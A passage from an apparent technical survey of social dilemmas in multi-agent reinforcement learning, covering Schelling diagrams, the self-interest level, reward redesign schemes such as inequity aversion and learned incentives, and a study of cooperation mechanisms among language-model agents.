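With five agents, a full payoff table has 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots the payoff to a cooperator and to a defector against the number of other agents who cooperate. Let C(k) and D(k) be those two payoffs when k of the other N − 1 agents cooperate. The world is a social dilemma if

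C(N − 1) > D(0), C(N − 1) > C(0), and D(k) > C(k) for small k, for large k, or both.

Defecting pays at small k in the case of fear and at large k in the case of greed. (The original notation switches between counting all the cooperators and counting only the others. This version counts the others throughout.)

A public goods game is a simple example. Each of five players has one unit and can keep it or contribute it to a fund. The fund is tripled and then split equally among all five, whether they contributed or not. When k others contribute, a defector earns 1 + 3k/5 and a contributor earns 3(k + 1)/5.

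| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor earns | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| A defector earns | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

On the diagram these are two parallel lines that rise from left to right, with the defector's line 0.4 higher. There is fear at the left end, where a defector gets 1.0 and a contributor gets 0.6, and greed at the right end, where they get 3.4 and 3.0. Any contributor can gain 0.4 by defecting, but each switch moves the other four players one step to the left, which lowers each of their payoffs by 0.6. If everyone switches, all five get 1.0 instead of 3.0.

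In other games the lines cross. With greed alone, as in Chicken, the cooperator's line is higher at the left and the defector's is higher at the right, so a mix of cooperators and defectors near the crossing is stable. With fear alone the order is reversed, and the group tends towards full cooperation or full defection depending on how many cooperate at the start. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, drew these diagrams for four small environments. They found greed in a four-agent Clean Up and in a game where agents clear snowdrifts, fear in a stag hunt, and both in the Coin Game.

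The version for many players has no counterpart to 2R > T + S, the condition that rules out gains from taking turns at exploitation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that this admits games where full cooperation isn't best for the group. In their three-player example, if all cooperate, they earn 2 each, a total of 6. If one defects, that player earns 4 and the others earn 1.5 each, a total of 7. If two defect, they earn 2.5 each and the cooperator earns nothing. If all three defect, they all earn nothing. The game passes the test of Hughes and colleagues because players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, and a lone defector gains. But the group earns the most with exactly one defector.

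Willis and colleagues see this as two problems in one game, a temptation to defect and a need to agree on who may. They reserve the term social dilemma for games that meet three conditions:

1. Each agent that switches to cooperation raises the group's total, whatever the others do.
2. Each agent can gain by defecting, in at least some situations.
3. Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

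The stricter definition is easier to reason with, but it may exclude environments that people usually consider dilemmas. In Clean Up, for instance, an agent that keeps cleaning a river that is already clean enough leaves one fewer agent to eat the apples.

### The choice of policies

All of these tests start with a researcher deciding which policies count as cooperation, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. How cooperative a policy is in a simulated world is usually a matter of degree, so they set thresholds on a continuous measure, such as the rate of firing, and left out policies that fell between them. The measure, the thresholds and the quality of the training all affect the four payoffs.

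Sampling poorly trained defectors can hide a dilemma. Suppose the defectors sampled for the public goods game waste half of what they keep. They earn 0.5 + 3k/5, which is 0.1 less than a contributor earns at every k. The diagram therefore shows no reason to defect, even though a skilled defector would earn 0.4 more than a contributor.

Unskilled players can also make an environment look like a social dilemma when it isn't one. If the fund multiplies contributions by 6 instead of 3, a contributor gets back 1.2 for every 1 paid in, so even a selfish player should contribute. But if the sampled contributors are clumsy and a third of each payment never reaches the fund, they get back only 0.8. Defecting then appears to pay 0.2 more at every k, and all the inequalities hold, even though the players' interests don't conflict.

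Hughes and colleagues tied the labels to visible behaviour by changing the environment. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. This makes the labels easier to interpret, but an agent that can't pick sparse apples may play quite differently from one that has learned when to hold back.

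The test isn't circular in the sense of always returning the expected answer, because the researcher chooses the policies but not the payoffs. A case below shows it failing. A pass shows that two particular sets of policies form a social dilemma, but not that the best available policies do. One way to check would be to train a new selfish agent against fixed cooperators and see whether it learns to defect and earns more than they do.

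### The self-interest level

The inequalities give a yes or no. To measure severity, Willis and colleagues ask how much reward the agents would have to share before cooperation became the best choice for each of them. In their scheme, called reward exchange, every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (sum of the other agents' rewards).

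Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward. Nobody shares at s = 1, while at s = 1/n all n agents receive an equal part of the total, which amounts to training on a team reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. It lies between 1/n and 1, and a lower value means a more severe dilemma.

In a two-player game, one can work out how severe the dilemma is from what a defector gains and what the partner loses as a result. If each player keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, the defector keeps s of the gain and bears 1 − s of the loss. Cooperating is therefore better for that player when s is below loss/(gain + loss).

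| Payoffs | Partner's move | Defector's gain | Partner's loss | Limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cooperates | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0.6 |
| Standard | Defects | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.8 |
| Negative | Cooperates | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −1 − (−3) = 2 | 2/3 |
| Negative | Defects | −2 − (−3) = 1 | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 2/3 |

Cooperation has to be the better choice in both situations, so the self-interest level is the lower of the two limits, which is 0.6 for the standard payoffs and 2/3 for the negative ones. At exactly those values a player is indifferent. The two prisoner's dilemmas researchers use most often therefore differ in severity, since players have to give away 40% of their rewards to resolve the standard version and a third to resolve the negative one.

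The standard payoffs are harsher because a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 while the partner loses 3, whereas under the negative payoffs the player gains 1 while the partner loses 2. The minus signs make no difference. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves s* unchanged because it changes the values of cooperating and defecting in the same way. For example, adding 3 to each of the negative payoffs gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the level is still 2/3.

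Severity measured this way differs from the patience that cooperation requires in repeated play. Grim trigger needs a discount factor of 1/2 under both sets of payoffs, so by that standard the two games are equally hard. The self-interest level is also a demanding standard, because cooperation must be the better choice even against a partner who defects. In the Stag Hunt above, the level is therefore 2/3, even though two selfish players who trust each other will already cooperate.

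In the public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the other four players' payoffs by 2.4 in total. Each of them passes (1 − s)/4 of their gain to the contributor, who therefore gets back 0.6(1 − s). This exceeds the contributor's share of the loss, 0.4s, when s is below 0.6. More generally, the level is the multiplier divided by the number of players. With ten players and the same multiplier of 3, it would be 0.3, because each of the other players would gain less from a contribution.

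Some of that decline comes from the rule of equal sharing. Willis and colleagues describe a ring of players in which cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises a single neighbour's by 3. Under equal sharing, the level is 3/(n + 2), which is 0.6 for three players and 0.25 for ten. If players instead share only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits them, they can keep three quarters of their reward in a ring of any size. A low level can therefore mean that the temptation is strong, or only that most of the shared reward goes to agents who had no influence on the giver's payoff.

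### Estimating the level in three simulated worlds

In a simulated world, nobody can calculate the best choice against every combination of partners, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by the same group, estimates the self-interest level by training agents at different degrees of sharing. The experiments used Melting Pot's seven-agent versions of Clean Up and Harvest (the latter called Commons Harvest) and a five-agent world called Externality Mushrooms. The agents were naive learners, each with its own neural network, trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

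Training had two phases, each run with five random seeds. The researchers first trained a single agent on its own reward and added others one at a time up to the full number, so that agents learned how the environment works before they had to interact with many others. They then reduced s in steps until the agents shared all rewards equally. Every stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. The researchers introduced sharing last so that the agents would already have settled into whatever selfish habits the environment encourages. If sharing could change those habits, it would probably work from easier starting points too.

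In Commons Harvest, the dilemma already appears in the first phase as the group grows. A single agent collected more than any larger group. Groups of two to four agents still did well in all five seeds. With five or more, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple. An agent that picks an apple gets all of the benefit, while the slower regrowth affects everyone. In groups of five or more, each agent's share of that loss was apparently too small to restrain it. Clean Up showed no such collapse, though the researchers had scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of agents.

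The second phase determined the thresholds. For each value of s, the researchers averaged the final collective return over the seeds and took the highest average as the reference. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference, to find which other averages were significantly lower, with a cut-off of p = 0.1. The self-interest level is the largest s whose average was not significantly lower than the reference. The table gives means and standard deviations for the values of s around the threshold.

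| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | p | Clean Up | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 ± 231 | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 0.01 | 3,646 ± 416 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | reference | 4,173 ± 374 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 0.17 | 4,613 ± 439 | reference |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 0.27 | 4,289 ± 674 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | | | 4,313 ± 504 | 0.17 |

In Commons Harvest, the level lies between 0.29 and 0.33. At s = 0.29, an agent values an apple that another agent eats two fifths as much as one it eats itself. At s = 0.46, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so some seeds must have recovered while others stayed near zero. By s = 0.29, all five seeds had recovered.

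In Clean Up the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29. At the lower end, another agent's apple is worth half as much to an agent as its own. Before they shared rewards, the three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and returned only after the apples had stopped growing. In a recorded run after training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and ate no apples, so its reward came from its share of what the others ate.

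Clean Up looks like the more severe of the two, but the ranking depends on a single p-value. At s = 0.29 its return was about 10% below the best, with p = 0.06. Under the more common cut-off of 0.05, that difference would not count as significant, and both environments would have the same estimate, 0.29 to 0.33. Noisier results also make it harder to show that a given s is worse than the best, so an experiment with few seeds, such as the five used here, will tend to report a higher level and a milder dilemma.

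The researchers then checked the two worlds with Schelling diagrams. The defectors came from a seed trained without sharing, and the cooperators from one trained at the self-interest level. In Commons Harvest, an agent got more reward by defecting however many others cooperated, and each additional cooperator raised the total reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of such worlds, instead found that an agent in its open version of Harvest did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. The rules and the policies both differed between the two studies, so either could explain the different results.

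### The world that failed the test

Externality Mushrooms seems designed as a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among the four agents that didn't eat it. An agent that eats a green mushroom immediately receives only 0.4, so red looks like the selfish choice. Agents trained on their own rewards, in the full group from the start, ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little.

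Sharing rewards didn't help, and returns fell slightly as s went down. The Schelling diagram shows why. Agents generally did better with the policies labelled cooperative, and the group's total was highest when one agent defected, which breaks the first condition of Willis and colleagues' definition. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. If an agent eats green, the others later eat the green mushrooms that grow, and over an episode this earns the agent more reward than eating red, so even a purely selfish agent should prefer green.

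The agents that ate red had failed to connect green mushrooms with rewards that arrived many steps later. Those trained in gradually growing groups did learn this, because a green mushroom gives its eater a reward of 2/n, which is 2 when alone and 1 in a pair. Both sets of agents kept all of their own reward and differed only in how the researchers had introduced them to the group. Poor collective returns from selfish learners are therefore not enough to show that an environment contains a social dilemma. Without the diagram, the researchers could easily have mistaken Externality Mushrooms for a social dilemma.

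### What the thresholds assume

The method depends above all on the training runs finding the group's best outcome. In principle, agents count as fully cooperative if they do as well as agents trained on a team reward, but the statistical test uses the highest average at any s as the reference. With either reference, the threshold is the point where more sharing stops improving these learners' results. The dilemma is resolved at that point only if no much better group outcome was available.

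In Commons Harvest, even with a team reward, the seven agents together collected less than a single agent had collected alone. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* acknowledges that they would all have been better off if one had followed the single-agent policy while the other six sat in an empty corner. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of coordinating when each agent learns separately. That may be right, but we still don't know how much agents would have to share before a really good harvest became the best choice for each of them, and the answer could be higher or lower than the estimate.

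A team reward isn't a reliable reference in Clean Up either. In Guo and colleagues' version, agents trained on a team reward averaged 970. Agents that valued another's reward at a quarter of their own averaged 1,260, and those that valued it at half averaged 1,780. A quarter is therefore enough to resolve the dilemma if the reference is the team reward, but not if it is the best run. Agents on the team reward may have scored lower because an agent rewarded for everyone's apples has trouble telling which of its own actions helped.

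The estimate also depends on the learners' earlier training. Agents that were trained alone and then put straight into the full group, without first settling into selfish play, reached cooperation even at a value of s slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. So the estimate is closer to the amount of sharing that gets PPO learners out of an established selfish pattern than to a fixed property of the environment's rewards. A different learning algorithm could give a different estimate for the same orchard.

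## What happens when the reward is redesigned to favour cooperation?

A researcher who wants naive learners to cooperate can change what the learning algorithm maximises without changing the algorithm itself. In reward redesign, the environment gives out apples or points as before, but each agent learns from a new reward that a formula calculates from them. The usual designs reward agents for the group's total, for other agents' rewards, for keeping rewards equal, or for doing what another agent wants.

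### Team rewards

The simplest design gives every agent the group's average:

r′ᵢ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

In the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, each player then gets 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Cooperating raises a player's reward whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant action and the game is no longer a dilemma.

The agents still have to learn what to do, and a team reward makes that harder. Du and colleagues point out that agents can't tell from a single shared number which of them earned the reward and which were unhelpful at the time. In Clean Up, an agent might first clean the river in an episode where the other four happen to play badly. The total reward falls, and the agent learns not to clean. If five agents' returns vary independently and by similar amounts, their sum has about five times the variance of one return, so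 an agent needs about five times as many episodes to detect an effect of a given size. An idle agent also receives as much as the teammates who do the work, so it may never learn to contribute, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents on a team reward in a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts fail. In all ten runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Their combined reward was 0.18 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs and 0.31 for pairs trained on a different reward, described below. The team reward trains agents to maximise exactly this total, yet they reached a lower total than agents whose reward also included other things. Guo and colleagues found something similar in Clean Up,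 where agents that valued another's reward at half their own did better than agents on a team reward.

### A weight on other agents' rewards

An agent can also keep its own reward and add a share of its partner's:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + w · rⱼ.

With more than two agents, rⱼ becomes the average reward of the others. Under the standard payoffs, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. A player facing a defector gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant only when w is above 2/3. This agrees with the self-interest level of 0.6, because a player who keeps 60% of its own reward and receives 40% of its partner's gives the partner's reward two thirds the weight of its own.

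When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the game becomes Chicken. At w = 0.5, for example, a player's best response to a defector is to cooperate (2.5 rather than 1.5), but the best response to a cooperator is to defect (5 rather than 4.5). Moderately altruistic players therefore no longer defect for fear of being exploited, but they still gain by exploiting a cooperator.

Psychologists study this kind of weighing in people under the name social value orientation. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), competitive people try to maximise the gap between their own outcome and others', prosocial people the total, and altruistic people the benefit to others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to learning agents with a formula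 that isn't a simple weight:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − c · |θ* − θ|, where θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle θ describes how reward is split between an agent and the others. It is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° when it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ* and receives a penalty of strength c for deviating from it.

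The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, not on their size. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a target of 45° therefore receives no penalty for mutual cooperation (3 each) or mutual defection (1 each). It receives a penalty of 0.79c (45° in radians, multiplied by the strength c) when either player exploits the other. When c is above about 2.5, exploiting a cooperator is no longer attractive, but being exploited is even worse, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. McKee and colleagues call these agents prosocial, though in this game the penalty discourages inequality rather than encouraging a higher total reward.

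Their experiments used populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations, all agents had the same target angle, and in others the angles varied. The agents played in Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once an agent takes its last apple. The table gives average collective return and equality, which is on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

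| Target angles | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Clean Up return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations made up entirely of altruists had high but very unequal returns. Agents with a target of 90° are rewarded most when the others get all the apples, which can't happen for every agent at once. Most of them worked for the group while a few specialised in eating. In Clean Up, the mixed population with a mean target of 75° did far better on both return and equality.

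McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Their design doesn't quite isolate the effect of diversity, because they trained no uniform population at 75°, and an angle a little short of full altruism might do well without any diversity. They trained both uniform and mixed populations at 45°, and the returns were close. Among the mixed populations, they found some evidence in HarvestPatch that a wider spread of angles raised the median return when the mean angle was high, but no significant effect in Clean Up. They had also chosen the penalty strength that worked best for altruists.

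### Inequity aversion

The best-known redesign for these worlds is inequity aversion. Hughes and colleagues took it from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which describes how people behave in laboratory games. Each agent receives

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The coefficient α sets the penalty for earning less than others (envy), and β sets the penalty for earning more (guilt). The researchers tested different values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which later work often reuses.

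These coefficients don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because they barely reduce the temptation to defect and make cooperating much riskier. A player who defects on a cooperator ends up 5 points ahead and gets 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.75, still well above the 3 for mutual cooperation. The cooperator ends up 5 points behind and gets 0 − 5 × 5 = −25.

Raising the guilt weight β above 0.4 removes the temptation to defect on a cooperator, because the reward for doing so, 5 − 5β, falls below the 3 from mutual cooperation. The fear of being exploited remains, because an exploited player still gets at most 0 while mutual defection gives 1. The game is now a Stag Hunt. With β = 0.5 and no envy, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 2/3. With envy at 5, that threshold rises to 98%. In both cases, two learners that start out cooperating half the time and don't react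 to each other's moves would still drift into defection.

Simulated worlds differ from the payoff table in two ways that matter here. Agents in a world rarely get their rewards at the same step, so Hughes and colleagues compare smoothed rewards, which they update by

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast past rewards fade. A single apple therefore counts at many steps. If the smoothed reward fades by 4% per step, an apple adds up to 25 over time, and an agent that eats while nobody else does pays 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 in guilt for an apple worth 1. A coefficient that is trivial in a payoff table can thus be decisive in a world.

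Agents in these worlds can also fine one another with the beam. The sender loses a point for each fine, so a selfish agent has no immediate reason to use it, but an envious agent does. In a group of five, if one other agent's smoothed reward is 10 higher than the envious agent's, envy subtracts 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 from the envious agent's reward at that step, and a fine closes the gap at once.

The 2018 experiments gave groups of five agents either guilt or envy and compared them with selfish A3C learners. Guilt helped in Clean Up. When all five agents had it, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the collective return was high. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped slightly, but envy helped much more. One envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much.

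Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents can learn from each penalty. In Clean Up, a guilty agent quickly learns that it can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that gives the others apples. In Harvest, guilt depends on the exact arrangement of apples from moment to moment and gives an agent little information about when to hold back, whereas a fine arrives just as the agent overharvests. Delaying the penalty removed its benefit in both games. This supports their view that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because it immediately penalises behaviour whose real harm comes much later.

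Both solutions have drawbacks. The envious agent in Harvest saved the apples, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. Guilt works without fines, but only if most of the group has it. The public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3 shows why. A player gains 0.4 by keeping its unit, and it ends up 1 ahead of each of the k others who contribute. Guilt therefore lowers its reward by βk/4. With β = 0.6, that is 0.6 when all four others contribute, 0.45 when three do and 0.3 when two do. The player contributes in the first two cases, where guilt outweighs the 0.4 gain, and defects in the last. The researchers describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

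### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues combined a weight on the partner's reward with a dislike of inequality. For two agents, their formula is

u = (a · Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a) · Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two agents' returns from the current step onwards and a is the weight on one's own. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ pull the result towards the smaller return, so that unequal outcomes count for less.

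The two ingredients can work against each other. Wei and colleagues used a = 0.3 throughout, with ρ = 0.6 in Harvest and ρ = 0.2 in Clean Up. With the standard payoffs, ρ = 0.6 makes cooperation dominant, since an exploited cooperator gets about 2.8, more than the 1 each player gets from mutual defection. With ρ = 0.2, the exploited cooperator gets only 0.84, so players again have the reason to defect found in a Stag Hunt, the fear of being exploited.

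In the version of Clean Up with unreliable cleaning, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the combined reward, in two with inequity-averse rewards, and in none with a selfish or a team reward. Agents with the combined reward cleaned only slightly more often than those with the team reward (30% of steps against 28%), but each cleaning action brought in about 60% more reward. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined reward. Agents with the combined reward also did best in Harvest, earning 0.72 per step against 0.58 with the team reward, though this comparison used a single random seed.

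These results come from experiments with two agents, and the researchers tuned a and ρ separately for each game. When they lowered the weight on an agent's own reward too far, equality collapsed, much as it did among the altruistic agents studied by McKee and colleagues.

### Gifts and learned incentives

In the designs so far, the researcher fixes in advance how much each agent cares about the others. Gifting leaves that decision to the agents. In the version that Kong and colleagues use, each agent divides its reward at every step, and agent i ends up with

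r′ᵢ = w₁ᵢ · r₁ + w₂ᵢ · r₂ + … + w_Nᵢ · r_N,

where wⱼᵢ is the share of agent j's reward that goes to agent i, and wᵢᵢ is the share that i keeps. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the group's total stays the same. Reward exchange is the special case in which all agents give away the same fixed share.

Gifts can have more effect when they depend on behaviour. Suppose each player in the standard prisoner's dilemma pays the other g for cooperating. Mutual cooperation still earns each player 3, because the payments cancel. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − g and cooperating with a defector earns g, so cooperation is dominant once g is above 2.

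It is hard to get selfish agents to give away reward, because a player whose partner has already cooperated earns most by keeping it. A gift benefits the giver only if the partner learns from it and cooperates more often later, perhaps many episodes later, and a naive learner doesn't connect the gift with that later cooperation. Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by using a rule to set the gifts. Their algorithm, LASE, estimates how much better off an agent is because of what a partner just did, compared with what the agent expected that partner to do. It then gives more to the partners who helped more. In their analysis of two LASE agents playing repeated two-player games, the agents always cooperated in the Stag Hunt and cooperated more than half the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

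Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let agents learn the payments. Their method, called LIO, gives each agent a policy and a separate neural network that sets incentives. Agent j learns from

r′ⱼ = rⱼ + Σᵢ gᵢⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is the incentive agent i pays after seeing what j did. Training repeats a cycle. The agents play an episode, and each one updates its policy using its own rewards and the incentives it received. They then play again with the new policies. Each giver works out how slightly different incentives would have changed the others' updates, and through them its own environment reward in the second episode. It adjusts its incentives in the direction that would have raised that reward, minus a cost for what it pays. LIO is thus a form of opponent shaping that works through payments.

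Yang and colleagues built a small game, the Escape Room, to show what LIO adds. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Selfish learners never solved the game. Learners with an ordinary "give reward" action solved it in some runs but not others, whereas pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. In Clean Up with two agents, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward came close to that of a centrally trained pair.

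In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, two LIO agents came close to full cooperation. When paired with a selfish learner, a LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. Counting only the environment's payoffs, the LIO agent got nearly 0 and its partner nearly −3, the worst payoff in the game. The partner kept cooperating because the LIO agent's rewards made up for the loss.

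The incentives also add reward to the system, because the training procedure counts them against the network that sets them but doesn't deduct them from the giver's reward. Kong and colleagues object that this partly changes the original game. An incentive also has to outweigh the gain from defecting, so its effect depends on the size of the payoffs, which matters for later schemes such as MATE and DRIVE too.

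### Are the agents solving an easier game?

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) extend the objection to reward shaping in general, writing that it "blurs the line between the problem setting" and the method. If a researcher changes the rewards until cooperation pays, the agents may be cooperating because they no longer face a social dilemma. Their examples of reward shaping include gifting and rewards for influencing others or following conventions. They don't mention inequity aversion, but the argument applies to any redesigned reward. The table shows how several redesigned rewards change the standard prisoner's dilemma.

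| Reward | Defects on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Is exploited | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Team average | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | No dilemma |
| Weight of 0.5 on partner | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| Weight of 0.7 on partner | 5 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 | No dilemma |
| Envy 5, guilt 0.05 | 4.75 | 3 | 1 | −25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
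| Guilt 0.5, no envy | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |
| Gift of 2.5 for cooperating | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | No dilemma |

The objection is strongest where the last column reads "no dilemma". A naive learner that cooperates there has learned to take the better of two actions, which it could do anyway. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken rows, the agents still face a difficult problem, but not the original one. A side experiment by Hughes and colleagues illustrates how far a redesigned reward can move an agent away from pursuing the original reward. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave their own apples to a player in another room, who could do nothing for them in return.

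The argument for redesigning rewards is that people can change them in practice too. A company that trains a fleet of delivery robots decides what they maximise, and if a weight of 0.7 makes them share a road sensibly, the company doesn't have to train them selfishly first. When parties have separate interests, contracts, fines and taxes change what they gain from defecting. A method that finds good incentives is therefore useful even if the agents that respond to them are simple.

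I find this reply convincing for a designer who controls every agent, or for payments that somebody actually makes.

The case for redesigning the reward is weaker when each party trains its own agent. An agent that puts a weight of 0.7 on its partner's reward keeps cooperating with a selfish partner, which leaves its owner with 0 and the other side with 5. Each owner would therefore prefer the other to adopt the weight.

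A fair test of a redesigned reward should score the agents on the original reward, because the redesigned one can hide a loss. With incentives counted, LIO's selfish partner did well enough to keep cooperating, but its payoff from the environment alone was the worst in the game.

The test should also compare the agents with learners that have the same information. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe every player's smoothed reward, which could help them coordinate regardless of what they are trained to maximise. Their experiment with delayed penalties is a partial check, since the benefit disappeared when only the timing of the penalty changed. Wei and colleagues' team-reward baseline is another partial check, because those agents also learned from both players' rewards.

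Finally, the test should include a selfish partner. If every agent in the group has the same redesigned reward, the test can't show whether the agents protect themselves against a selfish one, and guilty agents don't.

### Changing the rules for language-model agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an institutional approach on agents that run on large language models. They changed the rules of the game but not the models, and told each agent to maximise its own points. None of the rule changes created extra points or took away any action a player already had.

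They compared four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's record. In one version they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
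- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the models voted and then decided whether to use the winning design. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the player with the lower price gets a bonus. The six models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o.

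The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not computed |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not computed |
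| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. This was the correct choice given their instructions, so the score of 0.07 is weak evidence of how the models would behave with other goals. The same models reached 0.80 with contracts, and they mostly justified their decisions by self-interest. The score rose after selection because models that handled a mechanism badly became rare and the rest cooperated with one another, so the rise isn't evidence that any model learned to cooperate.

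The average for contracts also doesn't show transfers between players. When all models were equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

They also prove that each mechanism can sustain cooperation among rational players if the chance of further rounds is high enough and, for reputation, if the longer records are used. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the mechanisms differ in how readily these models reach the cooperative one. The models had the most difficulty with reputation, cooperating less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

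## Why do the size and offset of the payoffs change the result?

Some of the redesigned rewards above add a payment of a fixed size, so they work only if the other payoffs are not too large. In game theory, it makes no difference if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount, but either change can affect how a learning algorithm behaves.

### What shifting and scaling leave unchanged

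Replacing every payoff x in a game with cx + b, for any positive c and any b, multiplies the gap between any two payoffs by c, while b cancels. A player's best response depends only on which option has the higher payoff, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same. In infinitely repeated play, the change multiplies every policy's return by c and adds b/(1 − γ), which keeps the policies in the same order. Conditions such as γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) depend on ratios of payoff gaps, so c cancels and they stay the same.

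The constant b leaves agents' incentives unchanged only if they receive it at every step and can't affect the number of steps. If a fight ended the episode early, adding 1 to every step's reward would give agents a new reason not to fight.

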